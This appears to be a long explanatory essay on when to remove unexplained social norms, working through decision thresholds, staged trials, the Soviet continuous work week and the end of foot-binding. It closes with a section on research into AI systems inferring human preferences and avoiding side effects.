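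A search misses some kinds of function more often than others. Suppose that half of the 30 real functions work quickly and half slowly, and that the search finds 90% of the quick ones but only 30% of the slow ones. It still finds 60% overall, but 10 or 11 of the 12 it misses are slow. If the rest days have a function that the search missed, the effects of losing it would probably take years to appear, for example as a gradual decline in the number of young fish.

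## How much evidence to demand before removal

After the failed search, the fishing manager puts the chance that the two rest days have a hidden function at 14.6% (12 in 82), so they are probably useless. Whether to drop them also depends on how much the cooperative would gain if they are useless and how much it would lose if they are not.

### The threshold formula

Let p be the probability that the norm has a hidden function. Let B be the gain from removing the norm if it has no function, and L the net loss from removing it if it has one. Removal then brings B with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p, so its expected value is

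(1 − p) × B − p × L

Keeping the norm changes nothing, so it scores zero. Removal is the better choice when its expected value is above zero, which happens when

p < B / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the evidence threshold, the highest probability of a hidden function at which removal still makes sense.

Suppose the extra fishing over the next 20 years is worth B = 1, and losing a real function would do 20 times as much harm because the reef would take decades to recover. The threshold is then 1/21, or 4.8%. The manager's estimate is about three times that, so the manager keeps the rest days. Removing them would have an expected value of 0.85 − 2.93, or about −2.1. A manager who follows this rule will often keep customs that do nothing, and there is about an 85% chance that the rest days are one of them.

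Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) discusses a version in which a doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above H / (H + G), where H is the harm of treating a healthy person and G is the benefit of treating a sick one. Keeping a norm is like treating the patient, since it protects people if the norm has a function and burdens them needlessly if it doesn't.

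Djulbegovic and colleagues warn doctors against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the loss. A manager could easily do the same. Suppose other cooperatives lost 3 on average after dropping old customs. That average already includes the cooperatives that lost nothing because their custom was useless. If the manager entered 3 as L, removal would appear to be worth about +0.4. L has to be the loss in cases where the custom had a function.

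The formula also assumes that L stays the same when p changes, which may be wrong after a failed search. The functions a search misses are mostly slow ones, and a slow harm can grow large before anyone reacts. If the search cuts p from 30% to 14.6% but L rises from 20 to 30 because the remaining possibilities are worse, the expected loss falls only from 6 to 4.4.

### The value of waiting

The cooperative can keep the rest days this year and still drop them later, so the manager doesn't have to choose now between dropping them and keeping them forever. If the cooperative drops them now, it may not be able to get back what it loses.

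The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analyzed how irreversibility affects decisions made under uncertainty. Their example, as Sunstein (2008) recounts it in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, is a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve or open to logging. If they preserve it, they can still allow logging later, but once it has been cut down they can no longer choose to preserve it. If the authorities don't yet know the costs and benefits, it is worth giving something up to wait until they do.

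OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives a simplified version of the model. Preserving the forest yields 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it turns out to be ordinary. Clearing it later for farmland yields 140 either way. Someone who waits to find out can therefore get 320 in the first case and 140 in the second, which is better than either clearing the forest at once or committing to preserve it forever.

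The same reasoning applies to the rest days. Suppose a count of young fish in two years, at the cooperative that has already dropped its rest days, will settle whether the days had a function. By waiting for the count, the manager gives up two of the 20 years of extra fishing, or a tenth of B. If the days are useless, the manager drops them and gains the remaining 0.9. If they are useful, the manager keeps them and loses nothing. Waiting is worth 0.85 × 0.9, or about 0.77, compared with zero for keeping the days forever and −2.1 for dropping them now.

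Waiting can be the best choice even when p is below the threshold. If p were 3%, dropping the days now would be worth +0.37, but waiting would be worth +0.87. With such good information only two years away, dropping them now is best only if p is below about 0.5%, roughly a tenth of the original threshold.

Fisher later listed three conditions for this extra value: the costs and benefits are uncertain, time is likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one of the choices is irreversible. Officials can easily overlook the second condition. If nobody counts the fish, the manager will know no more in two years than now. The OECD likewise says that delay gains nothing if it cannot reduce ignorance. A committee that puts off a decision every year without studying the norm has in effect decided to keep it.

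Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. Sunstein points out that environmental decisions often involve irreversible losses on both sides, since money spent on preventing one harm may be impossible to recover. For norms, the losses from waiting can be much more personal. A girl whose clan keeps her at home until she is 20 does not get those years back if the clan abolishes the rule when she is 21.

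Little evidence exists on how large the value of waiting is in practice. The OECD describes research by Bulte and colleagues on Costa Rican forests, which found that the value of waiting justified somewhat more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. The manager would probably do better to spend time estimating L than calculating the value of waiting precisely.

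### What a trial is worth

If no other cooperative can supply the answer, the manager can drop the rest days on trial and watch what happens. Suppose a trial always reveals a function if there is one, and the cooperative restores the rest days in time to limit the loss to 2. The trial's expected value is then 0.85 × 1 − 0.146 × 2, or about +0.56. The chance of a hidden function is still 14.6%, which was too high to justify removal, but limiting the loss to 2 raises the highest chance at which going ahead is worthwhile from 4.8% to 33%.

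Now suppose the trial misses a real function 30% of the time. In those cases, the cooperative drops the rest days for good and suffers the full loss of 20. The average loss when there is a function becomes 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 20, or 7.4, and the trial is worth about −0.23, so the manager would do better to leave the custom alone. With these figures, a trial is worth running only if it would miss a real function less than about 21% of the time.

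All of these inputs are invented, and a manager would have to guess most of them. The table starts from the trial that misses 30% of functions and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Low and high guess | Value of the trial at each |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the trial catches the function | 1 and 4 | −0.13 and −0.43 |
| Chance of a hidden function | 4% and 26% | +0.66 and −1.18 |
| Chance that the trial misses it | 0% and 60% | +0.56 and −1.02 |
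| Loss if the trial misses it (L) | 5 and 100 | +0.43 and −3.74 |

L matters most because the manager is trying to value a function that nobody has identified, and plausible guesses vary widely. But L affects the result only when the trial misses the function. A trial that never missed it would be worth +0.56 whether L was 5 or 100, so the best response to not knowing L is to make the trial better at detecting harm.

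A trial may also cost too much to be worth running. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes two thresholds in the probability of disease for a doctor who can order a test. The doctor should send the patient home below the lower threshold, treat at once above the higher one, and test only in between. If a trial that never misses costs the cooperative 0.1 to run, the manager should drop the rest days without a trial when p is below about 0.6%, keep them without a trial when p is above 30%, and run the trial otherwise.

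### A thousand removals

An agency that removes 1,000 norms, each with a 5% chance of a hidden function, will wrongly remove about 50 of them. That can still be a good policy. If keeping a useless norm does 1 unit of harm and losing a hidden function does 10, removal does more good than harm on average whenever the chance of a hidden function is below 9.1%. The agency would prevent about 950 units of harm and cause about 500.

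Someone who removes one norm whose function nobody understands will probably never see any harm from it. But an agency that removes enough of them to expect about 50 mistakes is practically certain to cause harm, so it should plan from the start to find and repair those mistakes. Defaulting to deletion, as SweetREX does, makes it easy to remove that many norms without such a plan.

Rare disasters also matter more in a large program. Suppose one hidden function in 50 prevents a disaster that would cause a loss of 1,000. A reviewer who handles a dozen norms will almost certainly never encounter such a function, and will reasonably think that each loss is around 10. The agency should expect to cause one such disaster, so its total losses are 49 × 10 + 1,000, or 1,490, which is more than it gains.

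Mistakes in estimating the risk of removing norms don't average out if the same advisor makes all the estimates. Suppose 1,000 norms are removed, and each correct removal gains 1 unit while each wrongful one loses 10. If the advisor puts the chance of a wrongful removal at 5% for every norm, the program is expected to gain 950 and lose 500. If the true chance is 10%, it gains 900 and loses 1,000, even if no removal causes a disaster.

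A large program, however, can justify searching for each norm's function. If each search costs 0.1 and the searches find 60% of the real functions, the agency spends 100 and avoids about 30 wrongful removals, which would have cost 300.

### Is the caution just a liking for what exists?

People tend to prefer whatever they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) reviews the evidence for this status quo bias, including a survey of two groups of California electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Both groups chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with reliable power, 60.2% chose the combination they already had and 5.7% chose the other group's. Of those with unreliable power, 58.3% chose what they had and 5.8% chose the more reliable service at its higher price.

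If the fishing cooperative's members have this bias, they could make it look objective by choosing a high L in the threshold formula and then announcing that the result supports keeping the custom.

Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias: ask people who think that changing some quantity in one direction would be bad whether changing it in the other direction would also be bad. People who say yes are claiming that the present amount is better than anything slightly above or below it. Few values of any quantity have that property, so they need to explain why the present one does. If they can't, they are probably biased.

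The manager can apply this reversal test to the number of rest days by asking members who object to having none about having four. If they say four would be worse than two, they need a reason to think their grandparents happened to choose the best number.

Bostrom and Ord discuss several possible replies, three of which bear on norms. One is adaptation, the idea that generations of crews may have copied the most successful ones until the number of rest days was right. This defense is weak because engines and radios have changed fishing so much.

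Another reply is that making the change is costly, which is a common argument against the United States adopting the metric system. But a one-time cost has to be weighed against a yearly benefit. Changing a fishing schedule also costs much less than changing a country's units of measurement.

The reply that best fits the rest days is the argument from risk, which is also the reasoning behind the threshold formula. Dropping them could bring a small gain or a large loss. Bostrom and Ord raise the serious objection that unknown consequences can also be good. If dropping the rest days also had a 14.6% chance of bringing an unforeseen benefit worth 20, that would cancel the 14.6% chance of an unforeseen loss, and the expected value of removal would rise from −2.1 to about +0.85.

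The case for caution depends on hidden benefits being more common or larger than hidden harms. They may be, because copying successful people spreads useful practices and tends to weed out harmful ones. But bloodletting and the Fore funeral feasts both lasted despite the harm they did. The manager based the starting odds on eight old customs, one of them useful, and should also count how many of them did harm that nobody had known about. If one did, and its harm was about as large as the useful custom's benefit, hidden effects give no reason to favor keeping the rest days.

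Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test applies to fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believe, and that they overlooked a way to meet its burden of proof. The test is also hard to apply to many norms because they are not a matter of degree. A taboo on eating moray eel has no obvious opposite, so people tend to ask instead whether the community would adopt the taboo today if it did not already have one. Someone can consistently answer no and still want to keep it. A rule that somebody has just made up might have a 1% chance of a hidden function, while one that has survived some testing by results might have a 15% chance. With the fishing manager's figures, the community should decline the new rule and keep the old one. The strength of this defense depends on the evidence that the old rule was tested.

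It is uncertain whether AI advisors could use such tests on themselves. When Lee and colleagues told models to imagine the default reversed, the models chose inaction more often. In *CogBias*, prompts that warned three models about judgment biases, a group that includes status quo bias, lowered their accuracy by 4.4%. It seems safer for a person to ask the advisor both versions of the question in separate conversations and compare the answers.

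### When precaution forbids everything

A stricter rule than the threshold formula would forbid removing any norm that might have a hidden function. It resembles strong versions of the precautionary principle in environmental law, which call for regulating anything that might cause harm, even when the evidence is speculative.

The legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the principle gives no guidance because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Requiring long testing of new medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs, but other patients may die waiting for good ones. Banning genetically modified crops avoids some possible ecological harm but could deprive poor countries of cheaper and more nutritious food. Sunstein thinks the principle seems usable only because people notice some of the risks and overlook others. They feel the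 loss of something they have more strongly than the absence of a benefit they never received.

The objection applies fully to the strict rule about norms. Any custom might have a hidden function or be doing hidden harm, so if a mere possibility is enough to decide, the cooperative may neither drop the rest days nor keep them. In a later paper, *Au-delà du principe de précaution* (2010), Sunstein adds that temporary measures to freeze the status quo also have risks, and asks readers to imagine that such measures had blocked surgery.

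The threshold formula avoids this problem because it requires a probability and compares losses on both sides. It lets an official delete a rule about newspaper racks without proof that the rule is useless. Sunstein himself accepts weaker versions of the principle, which only allow people to act against a harm before they are certain of it, and he suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, while stronger evidence might justify a public warning or, if stronger still, regulation. Similarly, a faint sign that a norm has a hidden function might justify an afternoon of telephone calls, and a clearer sign might justify a proper search or a trial.

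### When some people gain and others lose

The formula adds up everyone's gains and losses, which can hide a conflict. Suppose the boat owners would receive most of the income from the extra fishing days and retire before the reef declines. The younger crew members would gain little now and bear most of the later loss.

| | Gain if the days are useless | Loss if they have a function | Threshold | Expected value of removal |
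|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat owners | 0.8 | 2 | 29% | +0.39 |
| Younger crew | 0.2 | 18 | 1.1% | −2.46 |
| Everyone | 1 | 20 | 4.8% | −2.07 |

Only the owners vote at the annual meeting. At 14.6%, they would gain from dropping the rest days while the cooperative as a whole would lose, so the rest days could be dropped without anyone being careless or mistaken.

If some people's gains or losses deserve more weight than others', the formula becomes

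p < wB / (wB + vL)

where w is the weight on the gains and v the weight on the losses. Giving the crew's losses double weight by setting v at 2, and leaving the owners' losses as they are, changes the total loss from 20 to 38 and the threshold to 2.6%. (In this case it is simpler to add up the weighted losses first.) Djulbegovic and colleagues include a similar weight in their medical formula, so that a patient who particularly fears the side effects of a drug can demand a higher probability of disease before taking it. The patient can reasonably choose that weight because the same person receives the benefit and suffers the harm. With most norms no single person is in that position.

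Caution is most dangerous when the people a norm hurts have no say in estimating B. Suppose the elders of a clan consider ending the rule that keeps daughters at home. They set B at 1, for some extra wages, and L at 20, for the risk that the clan will break apart, so their threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. The daughters would value running their own lives at 30. With B at 30, the threshold rises to 30/50, so the rule should go unless there is more than a 60% chance that it has a hidden function. The elders could do the arithmetic correctly and still keep a rule that does far more harm than good.

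An AI advisor that has heard only one side is poorly equipped to estimate B and L, but it can calculate the threshold for each group and show where they disagree. The people who bear the norm's burden should estimate B, and those who would suffer from losing its function should estimate L. Both groups have a reason to exaggerate, so a body accountable to both should settle the figures and publish them. For the rest days, that means a meeting where both the crew and the owners can vote. Children and future generations can't attend, so someone has to represent them.

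Some people will reject this kind of calculation altogether. Sunstein notes that when people call the loss of a species irreversible, they often mean that it is different in kind from losing money. A community may feel that way about losing a ritual, and a daughter about losing her freedom. The formula can't settle whether a clan is entitled to trade one person's freedom for another's security, even if the result favors the trade.

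### Thresholds for different losses

Because the possible loss, L, is so uncertain, it is usually more honest to give a rough range than a single threshold. Whether a loss can be reversed matters as much as its size, but only if the loss is worth worrying about. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, yet nobody takes special precautions against it.

The table gives the highest chance of a hidden function at which removing a norm still makes sense, with the gain from removing a useless norm set at 1. It assumes that everyone's gains and losses count equally and that nobody would learn anything by waiting. The last column applies only if people would notice the harm in time and could restore what they had lost. If the rest days have a 14.6% chance of serving a hidden function, and losing that function would mean a loss of 20, dropping them makes sense only under the last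 column's conditions.

| Full loss, compared with the gain | Nothing can be recovered | Half can be recovered | Nine-tenths can be recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 5 times the gain | 17% | 29% | 67% |
| 20 times the gain | 4.8% | 9.1% | 33% |
| 100 times the gain | 1% | 2% | 9.1% |

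## Removing a norm in stages and watching for delayed harm

If only a few places drop the two rest days at first, any harm will be easier to notice and undo. The fishing manager has to decide which places go first, what to measure, how long to watch, and what results would justify restoring the rest days.

### Test whole groups

A trial that lets only one boat fish on rest days may not reveal the harm of ending them. Suppose 30 boats fish the reef and the rest days protect spawning fish. One boat fishing on those days lands a bigger catch but takes too few fish to affect the stock, so the rest days seem useless. If all 30 boats then go out on those days, the stock falls.

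Even the whole cooperative is too small a unit to test, because its neighbors fish the same reef. If only this cooperative drops the rest days, any damage to the reef will reduce its neighbors' catches as much as its own, and comparing them will show no difference. So the manager has to compare one reef with another.

Some norms are dangerous to test on individuals. Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, and Mackie, in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), points out that anyone who had switched alone to demonstrate the advantages would have died. In Pakistan, where people drive on the left, a religious party told the pious to drive on the right. It withdrew the order within two weeks, after several serious accidents.

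In a group-level trial, whole communities drop or keep the norm. Each group, such as a block of Balinese subaks (irrigation cooperatives) that share water and pests, has to be large enough to contain the norm's effects. The fairest method is to pair similar communities and toss a coin to decide which one in each pair drops the norm. If the norm does nothing, the community that dropped it still has an even chance of doing worse. The chance that this happens in every pair is 1 in 8 with three pairs and 1 in 32 with five.

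Studying more people in each community helps less than studying more communities, because neighbors share the same weather, food and infections. The usual correction is to divide the total number of people by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each community and ρ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between communities. With ten communities of 100 people and ρ at 0.05, the 1,000 people provide about as much information as 168 independent people.

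The time between stages also matters. Suppose ten reefs lose their rest days one at a time, a year apart, and the harm takes four years to appear. By the time it appears at the first reef, three others have already lost their rest days and a fifth is about to. It is safer to end rest days at the first few reefs, wait four years, and then move faster with the others if no harm appears.

### The Soviet continuous working week

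In 1929 the Soviet Union abolished the common day of rest for much of its workforce without a trial of this kind. Most workers had Sundays off until then. In May the economist Yuri Larin proposed that factories run every day, with workers taking different days off. The country was in the middle of its first Five-Year Plan, and idle machines seemed wasteful. According to *Labor Days* (Wood, 2016), Larin's colleagues were unenthusiastic at first, but he apparently won over Stalin, and by June the press was praising "the great socialist idea".

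The Council of People's Commissars' *Continuous Work Week*, a decree of September 24, 1929, set a cycle of four days' work and one day's rest. Workers rested in rotation, so about four-fifths of them were at work on any day, and the only days off everyone shared were five holidays a year. Each worker got at least 72 rest days a year, up from 52 Sundays.

Measured by rest days per worker, the change was an improvement. But if factories assigned the days at random, a married couple had a one in five chance of resting together, and a family of four workers had a 1 in 125 chance. By October *Pravda* was printing complaints, and Wood quotes one worker's letter: "It is no holiday if you have to have it alone." According to *For 11 Years, the Soviet Union Had No Weekends* (Frost, 2018), in March 1930 the government began to recognize families' requests for the same day off.

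The new week spread faster than planned. The government wanted 43% of industrial workers on it by April 1930 but reported 63%, and the share peaked at about 73% that October. Late in 1929, officials were already claiming that it had raised output.

Time's *Staggerers Unstaggered* (1931) reported that machines then began to break down and wear out quickly without a weekly tune-up, and that assistants did executives' jobs badly on the executives' days off. The common rest day had given factories time for repairs and kept the same people in charge of the same machines, benefits that a planner counting idle machine-hours would have missed.

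In *New Conditions — New Tasks in Economic Construction*, a speech to business executives on June 23, 1931, Stalin said that many factories had adopted the continuous week "too hastily". He said that nobody was responsible for anything and that "large numbers of machine tools break down". He blamed the execution, not the idea, and claimed that the railways had made it work. He recommended that factories where conditions were unsuitable temporarily restore a common rest day, in a six-day week. Most factories switched that summer. The six-day week lasted until June 1940, when the government restored the seven-day week with Sundays off.

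#### How good is the evidence?

Frost writes that productivity fell, and the World Bank's *How long should the week be?* attributes the loss to poor coordination and accountability, but neither gives a figure. In the same two years, factories took on masses of inexperienced workers, ran short of supplies and raced to beat their targets, and any of these could have damaged machines. Nobody kept similar factories on the old week for comparison, and some factories reported adopting the new week when they hadn't, which would have made such a comparison unreliable. The best evidence that the continuous week did harm is that the government gave it up despite having strong reasons to defend it.

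The effects on private life are even less certain, since few direct accounts of family problems survive. Yushmanova (2019), in *Continuous Work Week*, argues that losing a common day off weakened people's sense of responsibility, increased social divisions and made Sundays more important as a symbol. *Time* magazine, however, had reported that the new week succeeded in making people forget Sundays.

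### What to measure

The Soviet case suggests measuring repairs, absences and time spent with family as well as output. The cooperative should likewise record the other outcomes on the manager's list and the number of young fish. It should start a few years before it drops the rest days, because without those earlier figures nobody can tell whether a bad year is unusual.

The follow-up has to last at least as long as the suspected delay, which can be much longer than one season, as the pellagra and cassava cases showed. When the delay is too long to wait out, people may be able to measure an earlier step toward the harm, but only if somebody already suspects that harm. For example, a village that shortens its cassava soaking can test the flour for cyanide the same week, without waiting for anyone to become paralyzed.

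### The rule of three

If 300 people drop a norm and none of them comes to harm, there may still be some risk. If the risk to each person is r, the chance that all n people escape harm is (1 − r)ⁿ. With r at 1% and n at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a risk above 1% would probably have harmed someone, but a smaller one could easily have gone undetected.

Under the rule of three, if none of n people comes to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

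| People watched, none harmed | Highest rate not ruled out | Possible cases if 100,000 people drop the norm |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The konzo outbreak in Bandundu affected roughly 1.3 people in 1,000 each year. If 300 people there had tried the shorter soaking for one year, there would have been about a two in three chance that none of them developed konzo.

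The rule also works only if everyone has been exposed for long enough. If a harm takes ten years to develop, watching 30,000 people for one year cannot rule it out.

Harms that strike whole communities are harder still to rule out. If a harm affects either everyone in a village or no one, 300 people in three villages count as three observations. Three villages without harm rule out only rates above 63%. (The shortcut 3/n is too rough for such small numbers, so this figure comes from the full formula.)

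A norm may also matter only in bad years. If droughts come in one year out of ten, a five-year trial has a 59% chance of including no drought. The manager's trial was worth running only if its chance of missing a real function was below about 21%, and for a custom that matters only in droughts, the trial would have to last 15 years. It would be quicker to look for records of past droughts, or to agree to restore the custom whenever a drought is forecast.

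The rule of three applies to harms that would not occur otherwise, like konzo. When a harm is already common, the trial has to detect an increase, which takes many more people. For the Fijian women, the yearly risk of fish poisoning was 7% normally and 4.8% in later pregnancy. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need about 1,800 woman-years of pregnancy with the taboos and as many without them. No village could run a trial that large, so a village trial that found no harm would be almost no evidence of whether the taboos work.

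### Why restoring a norm is harder than removing it

People lose skills they don't use. The World Bank cites evidence that long absences from work lower productivity. A practice that nobody fully understands is even harder to pick up again, because a learner can't work out a forgotten step.

People's expectations of each other also change. Suppose each of 100 captains stays ashore on the rest days only if at least 60 others do. The custom survives if 39 captains abandon it, but when a fortieth does, each of the remaining 60 sees only 59 others ashore and abandons it too. After that, 61 captains would have to return to the custom at the same time to restore it. If 40 captains separately asked an AI advisor whether one more boat would hurt the fish, the advisor could correctly tell each of them no, and the custom would collapse once they all went fishing.

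Other people also adapt to the change. Once the cooperative has two more fishing days a month, the owners may borrow money for bigger boats and the fish buyers may sign contracts for the extra catch. By 1930 Soviet shops, cinemas and government offices had adopted the continuous week along with the factories. The later retreat from it was uneven. Frost describes public transport running on a five-day cycle and many workplaces on a six-day one, while the countryside kept the seven-day week.

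The seven-day week was also easier to restore in 1940 because peasants had kept using it and newspapers had kept printing the old names of the days, so nobody had to relearn it.

### What to keep, and when to go back

A cooperative that drops the rest days should ask some groups to keep observing them, so that it has a comparison and people who can reteach the practice. If a norm takes skill, the cooperative can pay a few practitioners to keep practicing and teaching it. It should also write down or film the whole practice, including the steps that seem pointless, since nobody knows which ones matter. An agency can suspend a rule for a fixed period instead of repealing it, and keep collecting the data the rule required.

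The cooperative should also agree in advance on restoration triggers, which are results that automatically bring the norm back. Otherwise the people who wanted the change can explain away any bad result, as Stalin did when he blamed hasty executives. He also said the executives understood the problem but kept silent because they feared the truth. People who would suffer for reporting bad news are a poor choice to monitor the results.

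For the rest days, one trigger could be a count of young fish more than 20% below the count on reefs that kept them. Counts vary by chance, and if a healthy reef falls below that line one year in ten, acting on a single bad count gives a 65% chance of at least one false alarm over ten years. Requiring two bad counts in a row cuts this to 8%, but delays the response to real harm by a year. The stricter requirement is better if a year's delay would do little damage, but not if the stock could collapse in that year.

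A missing count should also be a trigger. Otherwise, anyone who wants to keep the extra fishing days can avoid the trigger by no longer paying for the survey. Because the younger crew would bear most of the loss, they should be able to invoke the trigger without the owners' consent.

### The end of foot-binding

Chinese foot-binding shows that people can remove a deeply rooted norm quickly when they do it as a group. From the age of about six to eight, girls had their toes bent under and their feet wrapped tightly, to produce feet about four inches long. The practice was extremely painful, crippled women, and killed some girls. It lasted about 1,000 years and survived imperial bans in 1665 and 1847, then ended within a generation. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, 99% of women had bound feet in 1889, 94% in 1899, and none in 1919.

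Mackie explains why foot-binding lasted and then ended quickly by treating it as a convention, like driving on one side of the road. Parents believed that a girl with natural feet could not marry properly, so even those who disliked binding did it. Protestant missionaries founded the first society against it in 1874, and its members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Larger societies copied this pledge from 1895 on, and one reached 300,000 members. These societies also explained the harm of binding and told people that the rest of the world did not do it.

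In Mackie's account, the pledge worked because it provided husbands for daughters with unbound feet as well as increasing the number of such daughters. To illustrate with invented numbers, let x be the share of other families that leave their daughters' feet natural. Suppose natural feet are worth 10x − 3 to a family and bound feet are worth 2x. The value of bound feet rises slightly with x because they stand out more as they become rarer.

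- When everyone binds, natural feet are worth −3 and bound feet 0, so no family stops alone.
- When 30% of families stop together, natural feet are worth 0 to them, so they are no worse off than when everyone bound.
- Above 37.5%, natural feet are worth more than bound feet to every family, and the rest follow. This is the tipping point.

Now suppose the education campaign raises the value of natural feet to 10x − 2 and lowers that of bound feet to 2x − 0.5. The tipping point falls to about 19%. Since 30% have already pledged, the practice collapses.

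#### Was it really the pledges?

The anthropologist Hill Gates told Mackie shortly before publication that hardly any of the women in her rural surveys had received anti-foot-binding propaganda directly. *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (Bossen and Gates, 2017) drew on interviews with 1,800 elderly women and argued that binding kept young girls sitting still to spin and weave. On this account, foot-binding declined when cheap factory goods displaced what the girls made at home.

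Marriage records also weaken Mackie's explanation. Among 7,314 rural women from the first half of the twentieth century, two-thirds did not marry into a wealthier household, and in most regions bound feet made no significant difference to their chances of doing so. Mackie's mechanism could still be right, because it requires only that parents believed binding mattered for marriage, and many apparently kept believing this while the practice was ending. But if they still believed it, something other than a change in marriage expectations must have led them to stop.

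Fan and Wu (2023), in *The Shaping of a Gender Norm*, found that both marriage and work influenced foot-binding. The practice was more common where men had more chance to rise socially, and less common where losing women's labor was more costly. An economic account quoted in Conversable Economist's *Some Economics of Foot Binding* (2019) attributes the decline to similar causes: China abolished its imperial examinations in 1905, girls gained more opportunities of their own, and textile factories raised the cost of keeping women at home.

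The pledge societies may well have mattered most in the cities, where reformers were active, and the economy may well have mattered most in the villages. Rapid local change fits Mackie's theory, but a sudden increase in cheap cloth could also cause it.

If Bossen and Gates are right, foot-binding had a function that many observers missed, which was to keep young girls sitting still to make cloth. That would not have justified continuing the practice, since it caused the girls pain for their families' gain.

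#### Norms held in place by expectations

Mackie's theory has some support from outside China. He later wrote that in 1998 he learned of villages in Senegal that had come up with the same kind of pledge to end female genital cutting, without knowing of his article. The pledge had succeeded in the village of Malicounda, and other villages nearby were devising their own.

People can sometimes identify such a norm by privately asking community members whether the custom should end and whether they will follow it. In a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students, 60% of the women and 58% of the men thought genital cutting should be abolished, but 66% of the women and 50% of the men planned it for their daughters. When the answers differ like this, advising each family separately to stop is likely to fail, and the smallest sensible trial would involve a group large enough for its members to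 marry one another.

The same survey shows why a reformer can't judge progress by behavior alone. Mackie expects opinion to shift for years before anyone acts on it, so a campaign may seem to be failing until just before the custom collapses.

Staged removal also needn't be slow. Each year that a community waited to end foot-binding, another group of girls suffered permanent injuries. When the harm of keeping a norm is that clear and severe, the first groups should abandon it at once, and others should join as soon as they are willing, while someone watches for unexpected effects.

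## Building and testing advisors that handle unexplained norms well

The fishing manager can estimate, search and run trials by hand. But if thousands of communities consult the same AI advisor, its builders need to make it do this work by default, and buyers need a way to check that it does.

For about a decade, researchers have tried to stop AI systems from damaging things that their instructions don't mention. They tested the early methods mostly on simulated robots in small grids, but each method suggests a way to handle a norm that nobody can explain.

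### Inferring what people protect

In an example from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), Alice tells her robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in its path. The robot can still infer that she probably wants the vase intact, because she has been walking around the room for some time without breaking it.

Suppose a careless walk across the room breaks the vase one time in five. If Alice crossed ten times without caring about the vase, it would have an 11% chance of surviving. If she took care, it would almost certainly survive. An intact vase is therefore about nine times as likely if she cares, which raises a 50% probability that she cares to about 90%.

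The researchers' algorithm does this for whole sets of preferences. For each set θ, it adds up the probability of every history that could have ended in the present state, s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = sum of p(history | θ) over all histories that end in s₀

It then picks the preferences θ that make the present state most likely. It assumes people choose almost at random between options they like about equally, and nearly always take an option they like much more than the others. The robot acts on a weighted sum of these inferred preferences and its stated goal, and walks around the vase.

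The cooperative's rest days are like the vase, because the crews could break the custom every new moon but have kept it, giving up about 25 fishing days a year. The algorithm would infer that the crews value the rest days and would leave the custom in place. That inference may be correct, but it isn't evidence that the rest days help the fish.

The algorithm can also be wrong about what people are protecting. In one test, Alice had used one of her two batteries to keep a toy train running. The algorithm inferred that she wanted the train to run, but also that she disliked having batteries, because the two explanations were nearly impossible to tell apart. On Yasawa, it might infer that pregnant women dislike moray eel. It would then keep the taboo but have no reason to warn the women about a toxic species new to the reef.

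#### Neglect and coercion

Inferring what people want from the present state of the world fails when that state reflects neglect. An algorithm that treats San Francisco's code as the product of people's choices would infer that the city wants its report on newspaper racks, even though the rule remained only because nobody had got around to deleting it. If cities keep 95% of the rules they care about and 90% of those they have forgotten, a rule the city cares about is only 1.06 times as likely to survive as a forgotten one, so survival is weak evidence that the city cares.

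Coercion is a harder problem. A clan's daughters may all stay at home because everyone wants that, or because the elders want it and the daughters can't leave. The model represents the whole clan as one person, "Alice", so the algorithm attributes the elders' wishes to the daughters. A builder could give each person separate preferences and unequal power, but observations from a single point in time would still fit both explanations. To tell them apart, someone has to ask the daughters in private or find out what they do when they are free to leave.

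Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that the algorithm would never learn that people want oxygen in the air, because people did nothing to put it there. A norm's hidden function is similar, since people maintain the norm and get the benefit without aiming at it.

A follow-up, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), extended the method beyond small grids by simulating backwards from the present state. It worked fairly well on simulated robots, but the present state could not completely replace an explicit reward.

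### Penalties for side effects

Another method penalizes an AI system for changing things. The crudest version penalizes every change from the present state. A subtler version, relative reachability, penalizes the system for making it impossible to reach states that it could otherwise have reached, such as those in which the vase is whole. Shah and colleagues compared both penalties with their own method.

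| Test | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vase stands in the robot's path | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| A toy train moves by itself and breaks if the robot steps on it | Breaks the train to stop it moving | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| The train needs a battery, but the robot's stated goal omits this | Lets the train run down | Lets the train run down | Supplies the battery |
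| A vase stands where Alice never had reason to walk | Avoids it | Avoids it | Breaks it |

In the last test, the vase would have survived whether or not Alice cared about it, so the algorithm learned nothing from its survival. When the robot was not given Alice's starting point, it considered routes that passed the vase and then avoided breaking it.

A penalty for any change would protect the rest days, the newspaper-rack report and the clan's rule about daughters equally. It would prevent wrongful removals, but it would put no limit on how many norms stay in place when they should be removed.

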